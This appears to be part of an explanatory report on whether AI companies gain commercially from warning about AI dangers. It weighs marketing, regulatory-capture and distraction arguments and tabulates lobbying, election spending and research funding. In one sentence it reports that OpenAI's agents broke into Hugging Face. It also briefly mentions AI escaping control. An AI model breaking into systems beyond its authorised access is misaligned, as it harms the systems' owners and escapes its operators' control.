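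An earlier warning would probably appear in the data on experienced workers. So far employers have responded to AI-related disruption, if that is what it is, by not hiring beginners. That alone can't produce 10 per cent unemployment within a few years. Employers would have to start dismissing people who already have jobs, but in the ADP data through June 2026, the rate at which workers leave their employers had fallen.

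## The charge that AI companies profit from warning about AI

When Amodei says that AI could put a fifth of American workers out of a job, he is also implying that products like his company's could do their work. Critics think the industry also gains from its warnings of catastrophe, but they disagree about how. Some say that fear brings in money and staff, some that it leads to rules that hurt competitors, and others that it distracts from the harm AI companies already do. Each claim, if true, should have visible effects, so each can be checked separately.

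### Danger as advertising

Serazio (2026), a communication professor at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that highly valued AI companies need to look as if they sell the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end the human race. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. He thinks the risks can be real and the warnings can still help to sell shares, whether or not anyone intends them to, and he doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

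AI companies now have a great many shares to sell. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed for a stock-market listing. It raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, the most in any initial public offering, and its shares opened 34 per cent above the offer price, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). OpenAI has not listed yet, but its president, Greg Brockman, thinks it will be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* (Perez, 2026).

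If warnings are advertising, companies should warn most when they need money and sound more alarmed in public than in private, and investors and customers should respond to the warnings. Anthropic's timing fits the first prediction fairly well. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown about six weeks before the IPO filing, and he spoke of misuse, economic disruption and loss of control on the day the shares began trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But he was already warning of catastrophe in 2023, so the listing can't be why he started.

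OpenAI's timing fits the charge less well. On 11 September, when the warnings were at their height, Altman said that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an ill-advised moment to go public. If danger attracted investors, that would have been an excellent time to list. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, also gives a financial explanation. OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June, after shares in Musk's SpaceX had jumped and then tumbled following their listing, and markets were still unsettled in September. Altman may have used safety as a respectable reason for a financial decision, which would also be public relations, though of a different kind from the one Serazio describes.

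OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the third quarter of 2026, but customers were not put off, and the company's annualised revenue grew by 70 per cent that quarter. Brockman credits business customers and years of investment for the growth, and nothing suggests that the break-in won any customers over. Serazio's own research gives another reason to doubt the charge. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, with AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. A company that believed danger sold its products would presumably mention it in its advertisements. If fear helps AI companies at all, it probably does so by attracting investors rather than customers.

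The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* gives the critics their best example. In 2019 OpenAI said that GPT-2, an early language model, was too dangerous for general release. It later released the model, and the main result was more curiosity about its work. The column argues that Anthropic used the same technique in 2026 when it gave only a few selected companies access to its Mythos model. It also cites research going back to the 1940s which found that people are more persuasive when they admit a weakness in their case, especially to an educated or sceptical audience.

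OpenAI feared what people might do with GPT-2, whereas Mythos had already found unknown flaws in several operating systems, evidence that the column itself calls unsettling. Software makers can confirm whether a flaw exists without trusting Anthropic. Saying that a product might kill its buyers is also much more serious than admitting a weakness, and companies such as aircraft makers don't advertise that danger. AI may be an exception, because customers pay for the same intelligence that would make a system dangerous.

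Anthropic's share prospectus is poor evidence either way. Its risk section runs to about 94 pages and warns that a catastrophic incident could cause more damage than the company could insure against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. American law requires companies to disclose serious risks when they sell shares to the public, and shareholders can sue over omissions, so lawyers include every risk they can think of, whether or not it might impress an investor. The prospectus also warns that revenue will not keep growing at the recent rate, which is clearly not a sales pitch.

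### Replies to the marketing argument

Warnings about advanced AI predate the companies now accused of profiting from them. In 2003, twelve years before OpenAI was founded, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how a superintelligent machine told to make paper clips might turn the whole Earth into paper-clip factories, as CityNews recounts. Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and in February 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Both remarks appear in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit that four non-profit groups brought against five AI developers in November. Neither man had an AI company to promote when he spoke, but Altman had one soon afterwards. The complaint also quotes him as saying in 2015 that AI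 would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime.

Many people who own no shares in AI companies are worried too. The median respondent to the AI Impacts surveys thought an "extremely bad" outcome no more likely in 2023 than in 2016, when nobody was selling chatbots like today's. If the companies' marketing had created the worry, that estimate should have risen as the companies grew.

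Jacob Coxon reports that AI executives express more fear in private than they do to the press. If their warnings were marketing, the opposite would be expected. However, this is one man's account, and he heard the executives as an employee, so they may have been trying to impress their staff.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, made that point in September 2026. He called the doomsday arguments science fiction that appeals to "a certain childish style of thinking" and said they tempt companies because they help "recruit certain types of folks". He is himself a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. If he is right, the companies that talk most about danger should employ the most worried people, and Anthropic's staff were indeed about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign "Pacing the Frontier".

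However, executives who didn't believe a story about extinction would be taking a risk by using it to recruit. They would fill the company with people who believed it, some of whom would resign publicly when the company's conduct fell short. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Coxon's, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). If that is true, the leaders believe the story at least as much as their recruits do. Fear can still help a company hire, just as sincere belief in a cause helps a charity hire.

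### Fear and regulatory capture

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open models, which anyone can download and modify. The same month Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Both had in mind that regulation can burden start-ups and developers of open models more than large companies. If a law required safety tests that cost $5 million, a company with sales of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with sales of $10 million would spend half. Developers of open models also can't guarantee how other people will use modified versions, so a rule that makes developers responsible for later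 misuse could end open release altogether.

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. He was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had published an essay about his own fear of where AI was going.

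Companies seeking regulatory capture would support expensive rules that apply to everyone and resist exemptions for small firms. AI companies' record on bills does not fit this pattern well. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53, which California adopted two weeks before Sacks's post, but that law puts its main duties on large developers and so is poorly suited to crushing start-ups.

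The charge is stronger against Amodei's newer proposals. If every company has to slow down, whoever is ahead stays ahead, and Anthropic is at or near the front. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China, where some of Anthropic's rivals are. But his proposed waiting period before a new model is allowed to help develop its successor would most hold back the company with the best model. A rule can also protect both the public and established companies, as medical licensing protects both patients and doctors' incomes. So the charge is a good reason to read each bill closely and see whom it exempts, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

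Supporting regulation has also strained Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) describes Sacks's post as the culmination of months of frustration with the company. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A company hoping for favourable federal rules would not normally antagonise the people who write them. Boasting about dangerous abilities can also backfire. National security concerns about hacking have delayed recent releases by both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Prothom Alo.

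### Distraction from present harm

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, and the linguist Emily Bender object that the warnings draw attention away from present harms. With two co-authors, they replied to the 2023 pause letter, arguing that the harm from AI is already here and comes from people and companies that use automated systems, including through exploited labour and biased output. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that predictions of doom and predictions of abundance both assume the technology is enormously powerful. *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of corporate power in AI, argues that the promise of superhuman AI helps companies dismiss objections to what they are doing now.

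Part of this argument is about language. Clark's essay called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". People harmed by a faulty machine can sue its manufacturer, but "creature" suggests something that acts on its own, and anyone who thinks of AI that way may ask what it wants before asking who released it. However, 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Clark added that "the creature is of our own creation", which puts the responsibility back on the companies.

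Talk of extinction and concern about present harm both grew in 2026, which is not what we would expect if the first distracted people from the second. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that ChatGPT had helped school shooters and offered guidance on self-harm, and eight more states sued in October over harm to users, including teenagers. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that those eight states want financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving AI unless OpenAI can ensure it is aligned with human values. Their lawyers evidently found that the two subjects strengthened each other. Each might still have received more attention without the other, and nobody can observe how much regulators would have done about discrimination if they had never heard of extinction.

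The warnings have not shielded companies from liability either. In their complaint of 12 November, the non-profits ask a San Francisco court to stop the five developers from building more advanced models, and use the developers' leaders' words as evidence. They cite Amodei's 25 per cent estimate and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The plaintiffs include the consumer group Public Citizen and the child-safety group Heat Initiative, which have long campaigned about present harm. An executive who admits that his product could be catastrophic will find it much harder to claim later that he couldn't have foreseen the damage.

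So far that cost is mostly potential. No court has ruled on the complaint, and investors bought Anthropic's shares enthusiastically a week after the non-profits filed it. The warnings have also put executives in danger. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that in April a man who believed AI would probably end the human race threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. He had a list of AI executives to kill. Executives may not have foreseen this danger when they began to warn people, so it is little evidence of their motives, but it gives them a strong reason to stop.

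### The profit in denying danger

Companies can also gain by playing down the danger. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the idea that safety talk is merely a commercial tactic "a convenient line for the accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible. Sacks was defending start-ups, and venture capitalists make their living by investing in them. Huang sells the chips that companies use to train models, so a slowdown would reduce his orders. While LeCun was dismissing the fear of AI as nonsense, his employer was releasing open models that strict rules might have stopped.

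For decades, tobacco companies protected their interests by publicly questioning what their own scientists were telling them in private. If AI companies were doing the same, their leaders would express less concern to outsiders than to each other, which is what Coxon reports. If his account is accurate, executives are more worried than their public statements suggest, and anyone who discounts those statements as marketing hype moves further from what executives actually think.

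Altman's reversal on government approval also fits this pattern. He asked for it in 2023 and called it disastrous in 2025, by which time OpenAI had far more to lose from a delayed product. But he has since proposed limits on superintelligence, so he has not simply moved from alarm to reassurance.

A company can also delay a law while agreeing that the danger is serious, by saying that voluntary audits are enough for now. It can promise abundance and warn of disaster in the same speech. On listing day, Amodei talked about his father, who died of a disease that later became curable, and about how AI could speed up medicine, then turned to the risks. Combining the two messages makes a better pitch to investors than either alone, because it presents the technology as powerful and the people in charge as careful.

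Regulators are beginning to penalise companies for reassuring the public about AI safety, too. Florida accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is. The Federal Trade Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing materials and documents on safety incidents, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

A financial motive for dismissing the risks doesn't show that the dismissal is wrong, just as a motive for warning about them doesn't show that the warning is wrong. LeCun's argument about the limits of language models would be just as sound or unsound if he had no financial stake in AI. Hussein Abbass, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who don't sell chips or models, also doubt the extinction percentages.

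### Job losses as a sales claim

The marketing argument is most convincing for forecasts about jobs. Dunham (2026) notes in *What AI 'doom trolling' means for workforce planning* that the companies predicting upheaval in the workforce also sell the tools. Employers have a reason to buy a product that lowers their wage bill, but not one that could cause extinction. The lower end of Amodei's forecast would mean about 10 million lost jobs. If each paid $60,000, an illustrative figure, employers would save $600 billion a year in wages. AI companies that charged them a quarter of the saving would take in $150 billion. A warning to workers therefore also gives employers and investors an estimate of the size of the market. Suleyman, an executive at Microsoft, which sells office software, predicted that AI would automate most office tasks within 18 months.

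Profit alone does not easily explain why Amodei proposed a tax on his own industry's revenue, or why Anthropic's head of economics wrote that he saw no significant effect on employment. Altman has also paired his warnings about jobs with proposals that would cost the industry money, including taxes on robots. But none of these taxes is close to becoming law, so proposing them has cost the companies little.

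Comforting forecasts about work also sell AI. Anyone who believes Huang's claim that people will lose their jobs to someone who uses AI has a reason to buy a subscription. A company can tell employers that AI will save them money on wages and tell employees that it will make them irreplaceable, and both messages help its sales. Readers have less need to rely on sellers' forecasts on this subject, whether comforting or alarming, because they can consult payroll records and surveys of economists.

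### What a motive does to a claim

A roofer who says a roof leaks stands to gain from the repair, but the roof may still leak. Rejecting his claim because of his motive is an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. The sensible response is to look in the attic or ask someone who doesn't repair roofs.

His interest does matter if nobody can inspect the roof. How much it should matter depends on how likely he would have been to say the same thing if the roof were sound. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is serious, and then hears a warning. Her new estimate can be calculated with Bayes' rule. The percentages below are invented.

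| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is serious | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Gains somewhat by warning | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Warns regardless of the truth | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Gains by denying the danger | 30% | 2% | 63% |

For the speaker with no stake, the calculation is 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.31. A strong motive to warn can make a warning worthless as evidence, which leaves the listener's estimate at 10 per cent. The warning can't lower her estimate further unless the speaker is *more* likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. People who conclude that AI must be safe because its makers profit from fear are treating a worthless warning as evidence of safety. The same calculation applies to reassurance. A chip seller who would say "don't worry" whether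 or not there was danger gives the listener no reason to worry less.

Executives of AI companies are hard to place in the table because a warning can both help and hurt them. It may please investors and recruits but also alarm regulators and give plaintiffs something to quote. It is therefore difficult to say whether a particular statement goes against the speaker's interest, which would normally give it extra weight. It helps to ask who the audience was and what the speaker stood to lose by making the statement.

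Discounting a company's warning is most justified when listeners have only the company's word, as when it describes an unreleased model that outsiders can't test. It is much less justified when they can check the evidence, as software makers could with the flaws that Mythos found. Discounting also makes little difference when people with nothing to sell support the same conclusion. Ignoring every executive's statement would still leave the latest AI Impacts survey, in which about half the respondents gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a chance of at least 10 per cent.

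An executive's proposed solutions usually deserve more suspicion than his warnings. Academics who own no part of Anthropic support Amodei's claim that AI systems may escape control. But Anthropic stands to benefit from his claims that careful companies should stay at the front and that a slowdown is safe only while America leads. Someone who believes him about the danger should still seek independent opinions on those two claims.

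## Financial ties, lobbying and research funding

American companies have to disclose what they spend on lobbying, and political committees have to disclose most of what they raise and spend, but an executive's motives can't be looked up.

### Lobbying

Companies report their federal lobbying every quarter. The table gives totals for six of them, from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), except Anthropic's 2025 total, which comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Issue One campaigns against the technology industry's political influence, but it takes these totals from the official filings.

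| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $6.0 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | about $3 million |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million | $1.3 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $2.0 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $1.2 million |

These are small sums for such companies. Meta spent about 0.013 per cent of its $201 billion revenue on federal lobbying in 2025. The younger companies' spending is growing fastest. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports $2.11 million and $1.53 million for the third. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent about $5.7 million, nearly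 twice its total for all of 2025, and OpenAI spent about $3.7 million.

The filings list subjects and bills, but not how much a company spent on each or which side it took. Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI. Anthropic's lobbyists covered export controls, safety standards and the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI discussed oversight of its most advanced models and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Such protection could help companies coordinate on safety, but it could also help them coordinate in ways that harm customers.

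The imbalance is greater in California. Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying state officials in 2025 and Google more than $3.5 million, while Anthropic spent a little over $200,000 and OpenAI about $155,000, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026).

### The 2026 midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI regulation in the midterms. The table takes its spending figures and results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and its donors from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

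| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Leading donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz (venture capitalists), Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by the group's main committee |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

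Anthropic gave company money, whereas OpenAI's main link is its president's personal donations. Both companies say the groups are independent of them, though the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global policy helped to conceive Leading the Future.

Of these two networks, the one that wanted stricter rules spent more. But Meta put another $65 million into two super PACs of its own to support state candidates who oppose burdensome AI laws, so the companies that want lighter regulation probably spent more overall. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, overstated the imbalance when he told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

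It's hard to tell what effect the money had. Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many of them had safe seats. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in June although Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million opposing him. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who went on to support state AI regulation. The money may mostly influence politicians whom nobody attacks. Catherine Bracy, whose non-profit favours AI regulation, told CalMatters that legislators see the money available and worry about what would happen if a company spent it against them.

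Leading the Future also lost a donation over the Bores race. Brockman had given it $25 million of his own money and planned to give the same again, but he cancelled the second donation after many OpenAI employees objected.

Anthropic's $40 million is equally consistent with its public position that AI needs stronger rules and with the charge that it seeks regulatory capture, because a company with either motive would support the same candidates. Better evidence of a company's motive is what it asks legislators to write.

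### What the companies asked for in SB 1047

The companies made their requests about California's SB 1047 in writing. The bill, which passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1 in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to adopt a safety plan to prevent catastrophes, defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. An early version would have let the state sue a developer for inadequate precautions even if no harm had occurred.

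On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it would support the bill only with changes. It agreed that companies lack enough incentive to manage catastrophic risks on their own. But it wanted the state to hold developers responsible after a catastrophe instead of deciding beforehand what they must do to prevent one. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that its own safety policy had proved ambiguous when first applied to a product.

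The legislature amended the bill in August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the result, mostly as Anthropic (2024) described it to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August.

| Anthropic's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop the new state agency for frontier models | Accepted, but an existing agency got some of its powers |
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly accepted, though the attorney general could still seek court orders |
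| Let the quality of a developer's safety plan affect its liability after a catastrophe | Accepted |
| Remove criminal penalties for perjury | Accepted |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident | Rejected |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud providers | Rejected |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Not addressed to Anthropic's satisfaction |

Anthropic now thought the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it wasn't certain. It also warned that Congress would probably not act in time, and two years later there is still no federal statute on frontier model safety.

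These requests do not fit the charge of regulatory capture well, because Anthropic wanted lighter duties for large developers, including itself, and approved of the bill largely exempting smaller ones. They are more consistent with an ordinary wish to limit its own legal exposure. There was a good argument for flexibility in 2024, but a lawsuit after the event would not remedy the worst outcomes Anthropic warns about.

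OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter dated the same day as Anthropic's. It supported the aim of safe development but wanted Congress to regulate frontier models, because they affect national security. It also feared that companies and engineers would leave California. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that the letter didn't criticise a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is a little unfair, since OpenAI did object to state officials enforcing rules on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. No federal law put duties like SB 1047's on developers, and the three federal bills OpenAI said it supported would not have done so, since they dealt with research, education and a government institute for AI safety.

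Meta objected that developers of open models couldn't control what other people did with them. Google also opposed the bill and spent about $10 million in California that year to defeat AI regulation and a separate bill on funding journalism. Some employees disagreed with their employers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) began its analysis with a letter from current and former staff of frontier AI companies, who warned that loss of control could lead to human extinction.

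Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest models, and smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendment removed much of the act's force. According to the San Francisco Public Press, it cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, removed a ban on releasing unsafe models, and copied large parts of California's milder SB 53. Developers would no longer have to report the theft of a model, for example, unless it led to death or injury.

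Andrew Gounardes, one of the RAISE Act's two sponsors, said the governor's office had insisted on California's approach and that he had felt heavy pressure from venture capitalists. The American Innovators Network, an industry group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the act and other New York bills, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Lobbying probably contributed to the result, but the negotiations were private, and Hochul may also have had her own reasons for wanting the two states' laws to match.

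### Researchers' ties to companies

Researchers at frontier AI companies usually hold shares in their employer, so a law that halved a company's value would cost many of its researchers more than a year's pay. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and its employees can now work out the value of their stakes from the published share price.

Many academics also have financial ties to large technology companies. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), examined the public records of computer science professors at Toronto, Stanford, Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Among those whose funding they could trace, 52 per cent had received money from a large technology company. The share rose to 84 per cent when they included funding during graduate study and previous jobs at such companies. They compared this funding with the tobacco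 industry's funding of medical research. They didn't test whether the funded professors reached conclusions that suited the companies.

In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. They also found that companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024 to industry.

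Academics who study the most capable models depend on companies for access to them. Some companies also give grants and free computing. OpenAI, for example, announced $10 million in grants at the end of 2023 for research on controlling superhuman AI. A researcher who hopes for another grant has a reason to avoid criticizing the company, but not necessarily to play down the danger of AI, because funding for this research depends on someone believing the danger exists.

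### Who pays for safety research and surveys

Much of the money for independent safety research has come from Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It has supported AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction. AI Impacts has also received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

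Both donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led its work on AI for years, joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. He is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister.

People who profit from Anthropic's success helped pay for the AI Impacts surveys, the best-known evidence that researchers worry about AI, and readers of the surveys should know this. But the donors were concerned about AI risk before they held their shares. Tallinn co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk in 2012, and Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. It's also unclear how a high estimate of extinction risk would raise Anthropic's value, since it could just as easily lead to a law that stops the company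 from training larger models.

Funders don't appear to have chosen the published results. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, published the superforecasters' very low estimates of extinction risk, which sceptics have quoted ever since. Funders probably have more influence over which questions researchers study. An organisation that considers extinction the most important problem will pay for surveys about extinction, while a team wanting to ask the same people about surveillance or wages would have to find other funding. This produces a large literature on one risk, which can make that risk look better established than others that fewer people have money to study.

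### Whether opinion follows the money

If a financial stake shaped what experts say, people in industry should answer surveys differently from academics. The known differences on the size of the danger are small. In Severin Field's survey, industry respondents agreed only slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, and chance could easily explain the gap because only about 18 respondents were from industry. Forecasts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel hardly differed by profession. However, the company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected faster progress than the academics did, which could reflect their inside knowledge, their employers' interest, or both.

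The gap is much larger when the question is about the companies themselves. In Pew Research Center's 2024 survey, about 60 per cent of university experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. With roughly 200 respondents from business, the difference is too large to be chance. Company staff may be more confident out of loyalty to their employers, or because they have seen precautions that outsiders can't see.

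Company researchers may also have trusted AI companies before they joined one. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers distrust AI companies, and that money never changes anyone's opinion. If a tenth of the distrustful and a fifth of the others take jobs in industry, 30 of the 170 company researchers (18 per cent) will be distrustful, compared with 270 of the 830 who stay in universities (33 per cent). A survey would show a gap of 15 points even though salaries had no effect on opinion. Anthropic appeals to recruits who are worried about AI, so selection there probably works the other way. Comparing groups at one point in time can't separate these effects from the influence of money.

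Comparing the same person's public statements before and after a change of job would be more informative. Geoffrey Hinton's case comes close to this. He did not sign the pause letter while he worked for Google. He then resigned so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company, and signed the extinction statement two months after the letter. His job evidently limited what he said in public. However, his opinion was changing in the same months, and he could afford to leave at 75, a decade after selling his start-up to Google for $44 million.

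Others had more to lose. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before his shares vested (became his to keep) and ten weeks before the company went public. Both men were plainly sincere, but the sacrifice may have seemed smaller to them than to others, because a person who expects a catastrophe by 2030 has less use for shares that pay off in 2029.

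Sacrifices like these can also give a one-sided picture of expert opinion. Employees who think AI is safe can say so without giving up their jobs or shares, so they have no comparable way to prove that they mean it. Some academics may have turned down a company's salary because they think its claims are exaggerated, but people rarely announce jobs they turn down.
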